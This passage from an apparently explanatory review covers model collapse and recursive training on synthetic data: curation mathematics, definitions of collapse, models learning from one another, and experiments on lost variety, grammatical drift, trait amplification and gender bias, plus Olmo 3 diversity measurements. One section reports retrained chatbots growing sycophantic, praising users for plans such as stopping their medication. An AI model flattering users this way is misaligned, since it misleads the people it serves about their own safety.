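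Replay does no harm if some fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the collection, because the generator can limit what it produces at first and ignore examples that match its own outputs. If the number needed depends on the language, replay can defeat every generator for some infinite collections. Replay does no harm to a generator that only has to succeed eventually, as long as the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be numbered in a list. But if such a generator must commit to one language in the collection, and the opponent can sample freely from that language, replay can defeat the generator even when the collection is finite.

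A string the generator has already produced may come back as an echo or as a genuine example, and the generator can't distinguish the two. A developer who deletes everything that resembles the chatbot's writing has a similar problem, because some people write that way. These worst-case results are about whether outputs are valid. They don't address how often a model uses a phrase, so a generator could meet the validity requirement and still badly overuse one.

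### What curation changes

Developers rarely train on raw outputs, and curation changes the mathematics because the judge's taste determines which phrases survive, rather than chance as in the earlier examples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models a process like the one in image generators that offer four pictures and let the user pick one.

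For each prompt, the model generates *K* candidates. A judge picks one, with a probability proportional to exp(*r*), where *r* is the candidate's reward, and the next model trains only on the winners. As *K* becomes large, the update approaches a simple rule:

new probability of *x* = old probability of *x* × exp(*r*(*x*)) / (average of exp(*r*) over the old model's responses)

Suppose 1 percent of the baking chatbot's replies compare yeast to a small animal, and the judge gives these replies a reward 0.2 higher than the others. This preference is mild, since the judge would choose the metaphor about 55 percent of the time if offered one reply of each kind. But each round multiplies the odds of the metaphor by exp(0.2), or about 1.22. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the metaphor appears in about 7 percent of replies after 10 rounds, 36 percent after 20 and 80 percent after 30. The creature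 metaphors in released chatbots could have spread this way, although this calculation isn't evidence that they did.

The process is slower with fewer candidates, because a response can become at most *K* times as likely in one round. With two candidates per prompt, the metaphor would reach about 6 percent after 20 rounds.

The rule closely resembles ordinary preference training. When developers use RL to maximise a reward, they usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues show that *t* rounds of curation with many candidates give the same result as one round of RL with β = 1/*t*. Adding a round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, so a developer who runs 20 gentle rounds may end up as far from the original model as one who optimises aggressively once.

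If curation continues indefinitely, only the responses with the highest reward survive, in their original proportions relative to one another. A judge who cares only about accuracy and rewards all accurate replies equally would preserve their variety, but one who slightly prefers a particular opening would eventually leave only replies with that opening. The average reward rises in both cases, so the developer can't use it to detect the loss of variety.

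Adding real data in every round stops the process from running to completion. The table applies the same rule to the yeast metaphor, assuming many candidates and human text that uses the metaphor 1 percent of the time.

| Share of human text in each round | Share of replies with the metaphor in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Adding human text to the training data limits the spread of a rare metaphor much better once the human share passes a threshold of about 18 percent. Each round, curation multiplies the metaphor's frequency by 1.22, and the human text dilutes it. Below the threshold, the dilution is too weak to offset curation, and the metaphor becomes more and more common. A stronger preference for the metaphor would raise the threshold. Saved replies from the first model would work as well as human text here, because only the metaphor's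 frequency matters and they also use it 1 percent of the time.

The general guarantee that Ferbach and colleagues prove has a stricter condition: it limits how far the model can move from the reference data only if curated outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training set, or a quarter for four candidates. They also prove that the average of exp(*r*) stays above its starting value, so a developer who mixes in real data keeps some of the benefit of curation.

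They illustrated these results with an image model trained on ten kinds of object. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model ended up generating almost nothing else. The mix of objects also became steadily more uneven when the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the object. The classifier was presumably surer about some kinds of object than others, so a reward meant to favour clear images also favoured those kinds. When two thirds of the training data was real, the mix stayed roughly even and the reward still rose before levelling off.

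The theory assumes that each model learns its training data perfectly and that the judge's preferences never change. The second assumption holds for a reward model that nobody retrains, but it may not hold for people, who might tire of a repeated metaphor by the tenth round.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether any of these results counts as model collapse depends on which of the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues collected one uses:

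1. Error on real data rises catastrophically.
2. Error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
3. Error grows without limit over successive rounds.
4. Variance shrinks towards zero.
5. The scaling law changes, so that more data no longer reduces error at the usual rate.
6. Whole categories of output disappear or blend together.
7. Rare outputs disappear.
8. The models produce things that real data would never contain.

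In the regression example, accumulating data counts as collapse under the second definition, because the error rises, and under the fifth, because a dataset 100 times larger is no better than the first. It doesn't count under the third, because the error has a limit. It counts under the first only if a 63 percent increase in error is catastrophic, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that papers often leave "catastrophic" undefined.

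Researchers have disagreed about whether models collapsed because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator, StyleGAN2, on a growing mixture of real and synthetic faces. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, since the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues find similar confusion over the language-model runs by Shumailov and colleagues, which the next section describes.

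None of the eight definitions directly describes a verbal tic.

### The case against alarm

Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic because existing internet data isn't deleted after a model is trained. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, filters are improving, and leading companies have already collected the human text written before chatbots became common. They therefore expect that error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. It may not matter if human text becomes a vanishing share of the total, because the regression proof still holds.

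Like Lambert's dismissal of collapse, this argument is much stronger against the catastrophic predictions than against the concerns about chatbot style, because it is about pretraining. Post-training datasets are far smaller, and a developer can regenerate the entire set with the newest model, which is closer to replacing the old data than adding to it. Post-training does have a safeguard that the simplest proofs leave out, since each new chatbot can start from a model trained on an enormous amount of human text. Nobody has yet shown mathematically how much that helps.

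The other reason is that the reassuring proofs show a limit on the average error, but not on the loss of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work linking the other kinds of collapse to whether data is replaced or accumulated. They expect some rare material to disappear, say that nobody knows how much or how quickly, and warn that the harm may fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. They think the focus on unrealistic catastrophes has distracted people from a loss of diversity that is already happening.

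### Several models learning from one another

Most of this theory considers a single model, but chatbots also learn from text generated by other companies' models. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) analysed a group of developers who share some public data, keep some private data, and retrain on a mixture that includes everyone's outputs. They found benefits as well as harms. For example, a company may never release its private mathematics problems, but other models can learn some of what its model learned from them by training on its published answers. However, the models can also become more alike on the tasks they share.

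A small example shows how strong that second effect can be. Suppose one company's human data contains jokes in 10 percent of replies and another's in 40 percent. Each company repeatedly trains its chatbot on an equal mixture of its own human data and the other chatbot's latest outputs. After enough rounds, the first chatbot jokes in 20 percent of its replies, halfway between the 10 percent in its human data and the second chatbot's 30 percent. The second chatbot's rate is likewise halfway between 40 and 20. The chatbots end up 10 points apart, although the human data still differs by 30.

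*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the links between models are symmetric and each model matches its training mixture exactly, the variance between models falls to at most 1/(1 + λμ)² of the variance between their real datasets. Here, λ is the weight of synthetic data relative to real data, and μ measures how tightly the models are connected. In the joke example, λ is 1 and μ is 2, so the variance falls to a ninth and the gap to a third. In tests with four image generators, more synthetic data and denser connections generally made the models more alike. The exception was a set of models that each retrained in isolation, which stayed different only because they were becoming unstable.

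Every model in that analysis has its own real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* shows that real data does not always protect a model if one of its other sources is unstable. Suppose model A trains only on its own latest outputs, and model B trains on 90 percent human data and 10 percent text from A. A's error grows without limit, and B's does too, even though only a tenth of its data comes from A. By the paper's definition, B also collapses, because its error becomes infinitely worse over time than it would have been with the same amount of real data.

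Serious degradation may take many rounds, though. In the simple regression model, A's squared error after *n* rounds is *n* times its initial value. B takes a tenth of its data from A, which adds about a hundredth of A's squared error to B's, so B's squared error would take roughly 100 rounds to double. A developer has more reason to worry about a source that is already bad than about one that would become bad after infinitely many rounds.

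A single link can also change the outcome for a whole network. In one of the paper's examples, several models learn from a teacher that never changes, and none of them collapses. If the teacher starts learning from one of its students, it is no longer a stable source, and they all collapse. Developers can avoid this by keeping a frozen copy of the teacher.

Language models trained on one another's outputs can change in ways that none of these proofs predict. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), Liu and Han had eight small open models write a shared pool of 2,100 texts, then trained each model on the pool, starting from its original weights. They repeated this for five rounds. Common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000 words, while words grew longer and the text became harder to predict. None of the models began repeating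 itself.

The cause was Liu and Han's use of sampling penalties that discourage a model from reusing tokens, since function words are the words writers reuse most. When they removed the penalties, the models started with 302 function words per 1,000 and used more in each later round, but they also became repetitive. The mathematical models leave out this kind of drift because they assume the developer samples from each model without altering its probabilities.

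Liu and Han also varied how much of the pool came from one model, Microsoft's Phi-2. Even when Phi-2 wrote 90 percent of it, the other models ended up no closer to Phi-2's style than they did with equal shares. They mostly drifted more slowly, and after five rounds they had drifted about as far as they did in two and a half rounds with equal shares. Human text also slowed the drift. One program for comparing texts showed the differences between the eight models shrinking by almost 80 percent, but another showed little change. The models restarted from their original weights each round, so a dominant model's influence could not build up as it might if developers kept training the same model.

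## Experiments that retrain language models on their own text

Most experiments with real language models fine-tune a model that has already been trained on a large body of human text. This is closer to what a chatbot developer does than training each model from scratch, as the TinyStories runs did. But nearly all of these experiments use small base models, meaning models without post-training.

### Losing accuracy

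The best-known experiments are in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a base model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original to train the next model.

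The researchers measured perplexity on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. When models after the first round trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the originals in every round, performance got only slightly worse, although those models also trained for twice as many passes through the data. Of the eight definitions of collapse, the runs clearly meet the one that counts any rise in error. Calling them catastrophic is harder to justify, because OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115 on the articles before any fine-tuning, so even the later models had learned most of the task from their predecessors' text.

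Individual outputs could still be absurd. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Repetition was a suspected cause of the decline, but penalising repeated text made the models worse, doubling their perplexity compared with the original.

The damage depends a good deal on the task. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that four code models' scores on a test of programming problems fell to nearly zero after five rounds of unfiltered self-training. One wrong token can break a program, so errors that a reader would overlook in an essay probably make code fail.

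Chat-tuned models can also get better or worse when trained repeatedly on their own text, depending on how the developer produces the data. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct got steadily worse at predicting Wikipedia text over five generations of training on text it had sampled at a high temperature. With the paper's own data pipeline, KITE, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept improving for nine generations, though by less each time.

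### Losing variety

A model could have a low perplexity while writing the same few sentences over and over, so Guo, Shang and colleagues measured variety directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023). They used OPT-350M, again a small base model, and ran six rounds of training for each of three writing tasks. Each round started from a fresh copy of the base model. The first model learned from human text, and each later one learned only from its predecessor's output.

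The table gives the results for human text, the model trained on it, and the sixth model. Variety of wording is the percentage of three-word sequences that are unique. The other two columns measure how much the texts differ in grammatical structure and in meaning, so their numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Task | Wording | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81 → 69 → 49 | 3.2 → 1.7 → 0.8 | 47 → 47 → 47 |
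| Scientific abstracts | 75 → 48 → 30 | 4.5 → 3.8 → 4.1 | 40 → 39 → 37 |
| Stories | 71 → 44 → 39 | 4.8 → 4.2 → 2.0 | 44 → 41 → 43 |

Variety in meaning stayed fairly stable, while wording and usually grammar became less varied. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 showed almost the reverse, with less variety in meaning but not in wording, so a developer needs to measure variety in both.

For stories, variety in wording fell 26 points in the first round, when the model was learning from human writing, and another 6 over the five rounds of self-training. Most of the decline in grammatical variety came during self-training. Guo, Shang and colleagues conclude that variety falls fastest in creative tasks, but the wording scores don't support this once self-training begins. They also sampled more cautiously for the summaries than for the stories, so the effects of the task and the sampling settings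 are hard to separate.

Adding new human stories in every round barely slowed the decline. Discarding the 20 percent of synthetic stories that a grammar model rated least acceptable made the decline faster, probably because such a filter favours ordinary sentences.

Abstracts in computational linguistics often end with a link to the code. The retrained model also exaggerated this convention. By the fifth round, one sample abstract said several times that its code was available and gave a different, apparently invented address each time. This is only one example, and the researchers did not count how often it happened.

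### Which constructions grow and which disappear

In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) argues that "loss of variety" is too simple a description, because some features of the text become much more common. Liu used five base models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), OPT-1.3B, and three sizes of Pythia up to 2.8 billion. Each ran for eleven generations, counting the released model as the first. In every round, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens from the same 32 prompts, and Liu trained its latest version on them without adding any human text.

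Before the runs, Liu chose 17 features and gave each a "structural depth" from 0 to 3. This is the number of nested grammatical relations a sentence needs to contain the feature. "However" has a depth of 0 because a writer can add it to almost any sentence. A question has a depth of 2 because it usually requires rearranging the clause. The table shows how some of these features changed in GPT-2.

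| Feature | Depth | Change by the last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | 0 | +44% |
| Em dashes | 0 | +29% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense ("walked") | 1 | +80% |
| Semicolons | 1 | −64% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Parentheses | 2 | −57% |
| Passive voice | 2 | −56% |
| Irregular past tense ("went") | 2 | −52% |
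| Subjunctive ("if it were warmer") | 3 | −53% |

One sample from the last generation began, "However, some argue that while some experts are taking steps". Such text would have scored as richer than the original on standard measures of complexity, because its words were 25 percent longer, its sentences had deeper grammatical trees, and 98 of every 100 words in a passage were distinct.

Liu's explanation is that a deep structure requires the model to make several correct choices in a row, which gives the model more chances to go wrong. Suppose each required choice reduces a structure's frequency by 3 percent per round. After ten rounds, a structure that needs one choice keeps 74 percent of its frequency, one that needs two keeps 54 percent, and one that needs three keeps 40 percent. Shallow features avoid most of this loss, and Liu argues that some become more common because random sampling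 produces them and each round of training then reinforces them.

Across all 85 combinations of feature and model, the speed of a feature's decline correlated more strongly with its depth (0.54) than with how common it was at the start (0.23). As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 on the same schedule with fresh human text, and the correlation with depth fell to 0.04.

The pattern is worth taking seriously, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation was 0.37, and chance would produce one at least that large about 14 percent of the time. Three shorter GPT-2 runs with different random seeds gave only 0.09 to 0.18, which is not far from the control. The control also used only GPT-2. Its fastest-moving feature changed by about 4.6 percent per round, or more than a third over ten rounds. A change as large as the 29 percent rise in em dashes could therefore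 happen without self-training, though the changes in connectives and question marks are too large to explain this way.

Exclamation marks are hard for the theory to explain because they have a depth of 0 and almost vanished. Liu replies that they were too rare at the start for reinforcement to take hold. But GPT-2 used about 1.03 exclamation marks and 1.16 hedges per 1,000 tokens, and hedges grew by 44 percent, so the threshold for reinforcement would have to fall in the very narrow gap between those two rates.

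The depth scale is also open to dispute. "Walked" and "went" serve the same grammatical function, yet Liu gives irregular verbs a greater depth because they tended to appear in embedded clauses in a sample of text. The pooled result remains significant when irregular verbs are moved to a depth of 1. But the top level contains only the subjunctive, and the prompts were all statements, which makes questions less likely from the start. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks rose by 44 percent and parentheses by 723 percent.

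The growth of connectives and em dashes may depend on how Liu sampled the text. Chance alone should leave each feature's frequency unchanged on average, so something else must be causing the growth. When Liu repeated the loop for five generations with unaltered probabilities, the shallow features as a group fell by about 11 percent. With more cautious sampling, nearly everything declined. The main runs used a mild penalty on repetition, and Liu and Han found that penalties of this kind drive out words such as "the". A passage in which 98 of 100 words are different can rarely repeat "the", so the penalty probably caused some of the changes here too.

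In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give frequency a much larger role. They ran ten rounds with two bigger base models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each round restarted from the base model and used 50,000 passages, with no human text added after the start. They sorted 50 grammatical constructions into quarters by how common they were and measured how much variety remained in each. In LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter kept 32 percent of its original variety and the most common quarter kept 88 percent.

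The researchers compare this to how languages change as people pass them on. Learners tend to replace rare irregular forms with regular ones, and the models did the same. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third round, while "went" mostly survived all ten rounds. Irregular forms fell by 43 percent overall. Constructions that depend on the conversation, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was the yeast that failed", disappeared after about four rounds on average, compared with almost nine for basic sentence patterns.

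Both studies found that irregular verbs and some type of question are vulnerable, but their explanations conflict. Rare constructions often need more grammatical planning or a better sense of context, so frequency and difficulty are hard to separate. Liu found that depth still mattered after adjusting for frequency, but only for 17 features in smaller models.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also tested how consistently the models expressed similar meanings with similar sentence structures. LLaMA-2's score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three rounds and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a developer who stopped after three rounds would have seen only an improvement. A filter prevented most of the later fall by keeping the 70 percent of passages that did best on tests of whether a reader could recover their content, but keeping a random 70 percent did not. Filtering can therefore protect structure or speed up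 the loss, as it did with the stories in the earlier experiment, depending on what it selects for.

### Whether a trait snowballs

Chatbot developers may worry that a slightly flattering model will become more flattering each time it trains on its own replies. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this with chat-tuned models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.

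The researchers used a small set of examples to give each model one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and gushing tone ("bliss"), a tendency to give harmful advice, or pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. In each round, a model answered everyday questions about work, health and other personal decisions, and the next model trained on its answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification.

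When researchers used SFT on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, restarting from the original model each time, traits mostly persisted or faded. The bliss trait stayed roughly level when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough initial examples it could last for 20 rounds without growing. Traits sometimes grew, but small changes in the setup could prevent this. With 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, the lucky trait grew until the model wrote little except emojis. With 26 initial examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth round.

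Roe and colleagues reran the cases in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the same first model, and the trait was hopelessness in 36 of those 43. When they retrained the first model as well, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 runs. They also trained models on free-form documents, to imitate web pretraining on a small scale, and found amplification in 12 of 270 runs.

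Sycophancy grew in a few of the SFT runs, and it was harder to spot than a page of emojis. The models praised users for plans such as stopping their medication, in fluent replies built on the template "You're not just X, you're Y", which the same training loop had also strengthened.

DPO was the main exception to the reassuring pattern. In each round, the preferred response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, and training continued from the latest model. Bliss and the lucky trait grew across a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly changed. Replies usually remained coherent, though sentences became very short in some runs. As the lucky trait grew, the range of plausible next words widened, so the models were becoming more extreme but not more repetitive.

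SFT trains each model to copy the last one, and a little is lost with each copy. This form of DPO instead pushes the model further from its original behaviour in every round. The researchers also reset the baseline for each update to the latest model, which limited the change in each round but not the total change. When they restarted from the original model each time, growth mostly stopped.

The researchers in these experiments assumed that users would always prefer the newest model, rather than having people choose between responses. They wanted to see what would happen in that case. The assumption is too strong for most traits, but it is more plausible for flattery, which users often like.

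Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found a somewhat different pattern for social bias in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions, and then for five rounds on biographies it wrote itself. They then compared how often it correctly recognised the professions of men and women.

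In one version, each new biography began with 30 tokens of a real one, so only about half of the text was synthetic. When training continued from the latest model, the average gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. The model initially recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses, and 43 points less often after five rounds. Five rounds on the human biographies alone left the average gap at 12.6 points, which is good evidence that the synthetic text contributed to the increase.

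When each round restarted from the same model, the gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round and ended at 17.9. The bias seems to have grown once and then persisted, rather than growing with each round. With fully synthetic biographies and continued training, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5 as the model became worse at recognising professions in general. Results for individual professions varied widely between rounds, so small differences between these conditions mean little.

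The evidence only partly supports Proskurina and colleagues' conclusion that bias appears before ordinary signs of collapse. Perplexity improved throughout, but they measured it on each round's own training text, which was becoming easier to predict. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42 to 32 percent. It also fell to 35 percent when the model was trained only on human-written biographies, so most of the loss probably came from training repeatedly on one narrow kind of text.

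### Why the results differ

The experiments vary in almost every respect that could matter.

| Experiment | Models | Chat-tuned | Rounds | Human text kept in training | Each round starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | OPT, 125M | No | At least 9 | None or 10% | A model chosen for its score on real text |
| Guo, Shang and colleagues | OPT, 350M | No | 6 | None, or a small fresh batch | The base model |
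| Liu | GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, 124M to 2.8B | No | 10 | None | The latest model |
| Guo, Wu and Yiu | LLaMA-2 and Mistral, 7B | No | 10 | None | The base model |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | No | 5 | The start of each text, or none | The same early model or the latest one |
| Roe and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama 3, 1B to 70B | Yes, for SFT and DPO | Up to 20 | None | The original model or the latest one |

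The model each round starts from seems to affect traits more than variety. Restarting instead of continuing from the latest model stopped most of the growth in traits under DPO and made the gender gap rise less steadily. Variety still fell sharply in both experiments that measured it and restarted from a base model. The kind of training also matters, since Roe and colleagues continued from the latest model with document training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found no significant amplification.

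Sampling can even reverse a result, as it did for Liu's connectives, and it also affects how soon deterioration begins. In the experiments by Guo, Wu and Yiu, sentence structure began to deteriorate in the second round instead of the fourth when the temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0.5. It began to deteriorate in the first or second round when they used 5,000 passages instead of 50,000, as the mathematics of small samples would suggest.

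Keeping human text in the training data helped accuracy in Shumailov's experiments more than it helped variety in the story-writing experiments. This comparison is loose because the models, tasks and proportions of human text all differed. Several of the loops described as using "no human data" also still prompted the model with human text in every round. Those prompts keep bringing the model back to real subjects, which would not happen in a loop without them.

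Model size is the hardest factor to isolate. Liu's correlation was strongest in the largest of the five models, so there is no sign that the effect fades with scale, but that model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence about a leading chatbot. Models of similar size also differ. *Break Step* (2026) ran the same loop on base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, reusing the same random seed each round. StableLM-2-1.6B was among the quickest to lose variety of wording, and SmolLM2-1.7B was the slowest.

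### How far small base models can stand in for a chatbot

Small base models are useful for finding out what can go wrong. Sampling and selection cause the losses of variety and rare forms, and chatbot developers use both, so there is good reason to check larger models for the same losses.

These experiments are much less useful for predicting which habits a chatbot will develop. Self-training can almost eliminate questions from GPT-2's text and make them more common in Pythia-1.4B's, so neither result shows whether a chatbot will start asking too many follow-up questions. Base models continue documents, while a chatbot has already learned to answer in a particular way, and post-training may have removed much of its variety before it is retrained on its own text. A rise in em dashes in GPT-2's text is therefore weak evidence about why a chatbot uses them.

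The experiments by Roe and colleagues come closest to a developer's situation because they included a chat-tuned model with 70 billion parameters and tested traits that users would notice. But they used single questions instead of conversations, only 12 test questions for each trait, and training sets far smaller than those for Olmo 3. They also trained on the model's answers alone, whereas a developer would mix in human text, other models' responses and filtered data. None of these experiments repeated a full post-training pipeline on a large chatbot for several rounds, so the size of the effect in such a pipeline is unknown. Until someone does this, a developer who repeatedly runs DPO on new preference data would be wise to restart from an older model, or at least compare each new version with both the original and the previous one.

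## Measurements of variety before, during and after post-training

Post-training narrows a model's output even before anyone retrains the model on its own replies. Researchers can measure this narrowing by saving a copy of the model at each stage and comparing how varied each copy's replies are to the same prompt, but the result depends heavily on how they define variety.

### Four measures of variety

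Suppose a chatbot answers the question about flat bread three times:

- "Your yeast was probably dead."
- "The yeast had most likely died."
- "I'd guess the yeast wasn't alive."

A second chatbot gives three explanations in nearly the same words: "It was probably the yeast", "It was probably the salt" and "It was probably the cold". The original chatbot repeats a single explanation, worded differently each time.

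The original chatbot looks more varied than its rival when measured by distinct word sequences. Its replies contain 14 pairs of neighbouring words, 13 of them distinct (93 percent), while the rival's contain 12 pairs, 6 of them distinct (50 percent). Longer texts contain more repetition, so researchers often divide the number of distinct sequences by the number expected in random text of the same length.

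Distance between sentence embeddings gives the opposite ranking. A program compares the embeddings of each pair of replies, scores their similarity, with 1 for identical meanings, and subtracts that score from 1 to get the distance. If the similarity is 0.9 for every pair of the original chatbot's replies and 0.4 for every pair of the rival's, the average distances are 0.1 and 0.6.

A third measure uses a classifier that judges whether one reply implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 if the replies all imply one another, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. The three replies about dead yeast would score near 0.

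The Vendi score converts the similarities into an effective number of different replies. For *K* replies, a program divides the *K*-by-*K* table of similarities by *K*, finds its eigenvalues λ, and calculates exp(−Σ λ log λ). Three identical replies score 1 and three unrelated ones score 3. With the similarities above, the original chatbot scores about 1.3 and the rival about 2.6. The score is easier to interpret than an average distance, but both use the same similarities, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

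### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues applied all four measures to 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about values. They sampled 16 replies per prompt and removed any written-out reasoning to compare only the final answers.

The versions belong to three training lines that share one base model. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line used data from more sources, including several GPT models. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and RL. The developers made the six RL-Zero models by applying RL directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

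The table shows how much variety of meaning remained after each stage as a percentage of the base model's, measured by embedding distance and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | n/a | n/a | 93% |

The Think model lost 62 percent of the base model's variety at SFT and changed little afterwards. The Instruct model lost 38 percent at SFT and another 23 percentage points at DPO. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. The Vendi score, which estimates how many different replies a set effectively contains, averaged about 3.4 for 16 replies from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 from either finished model.

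Variety of wording mostly held steady or rose. For stories, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in wording variety may be only because the base model repeated itself within a story, as base models often do at low temperatures.

Post-training made the stories better, according to a model judge, but less varied. In the Instruct line, SFT accounted for most of both changes. It raised the win rate against the base model to 93 percent and reduced the number of distinct stories from 6.9 to 3.2. DPO and RL together added about 4 points to the win rate and reduced that number to 2.6. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons. Its training didn't reward good stories, so it probably stayed varied because its story writing barely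 changed.

Instruct's summaries became much less varied during DPO, but their quality improved. On a set of BBC news articles, the distance between its summaries fell from 0.28 to 0.08, while the share of comparisons in which a model judge preferred them to the reference summaries rose from 52 to 94 percent.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out its reasoning made Think's answers more alike. They report that variety did not recover on any task when they switched the reasoning off. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. The distance between the final Think model's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, beating the references 12.5 percent of the time instead of 38 percent, so much of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries.

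### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, because there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers on six tasks that a program can mark. They measured the distance among all 16 answers to a question and then among the correct ones alone, using only questions with at least two correct answers.

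On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about half of the base model's answers were correct. The average distance between its answers was 0.172 overall and 0.135 among the correct ones. The finished Think model got about 93 percent right, and its average distance was 0.051 overall and 0.050 among correct answers. The distance among correct answers therefore fell by 0.085, which is 70 percent of the 0.121 fall among all answers. It would have stayed at about 0.135 if training had only removed wrong answers.

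Karouzos and colleagues put the share of genuine narrowing at 83 percent for following detailed instructions, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for the MBPP programming problems and less than 10 percent for the HumanEval programming problems. Comparing only the base and finished Think models gives higher shares for several tasks, including about 65 percent for MBPP. The ranking of the tasks is more dependable than the exact percentages. The method also compares models on somewhat different questions, because the base model less often gives two correct answers to a hard question.

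Developers can improve a model's accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most common one, but this voting helps less when the model's correct answers have become less varied. It works only if the model's mistakes differ. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve, but voting also helped it less than it helped a model of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, Think with its reasoning off and an RL-Zero model both got about 49 percent right. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as varied.

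### Training data, starting points and teachers

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. Instruct's SFT then raised variety from 38 percent to 62 percent, restoring 24 points, so the table is not evidence that two teachers produce a narrower model than many.

This suggests that broader data can partly restore variety to a narrowed model. But the Instruct data also left out the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software tools. Any of these changes could have contributed, and nobody trained a version in which only the number of teachers differed. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when a model loses variety but not how much it ends up with. Two lines of one small model, with a shared starting point, are weak evidence for a general lower limit on variety.

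The teachers were also other models, so the losses at SFT are evidence about synthetic data in general, not about training a model on its own outputs. RL did train each model on its own text, keeping what scored well, and on average it changed variety the least, adding 4 points in Think and removing 5 in Instruct. There were exceptions, such as GSM8K, where RL reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's, probably because the reward favoured one dominant way of solving each problem.

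The kind of reward affected variety in the RL-Zero models too. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's variety across the 15 tasks, and the one rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88 percent. However, the RL-Zero models were much less capable, solving 50 to 61 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think.

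### Whether the training objective narrows output by itself

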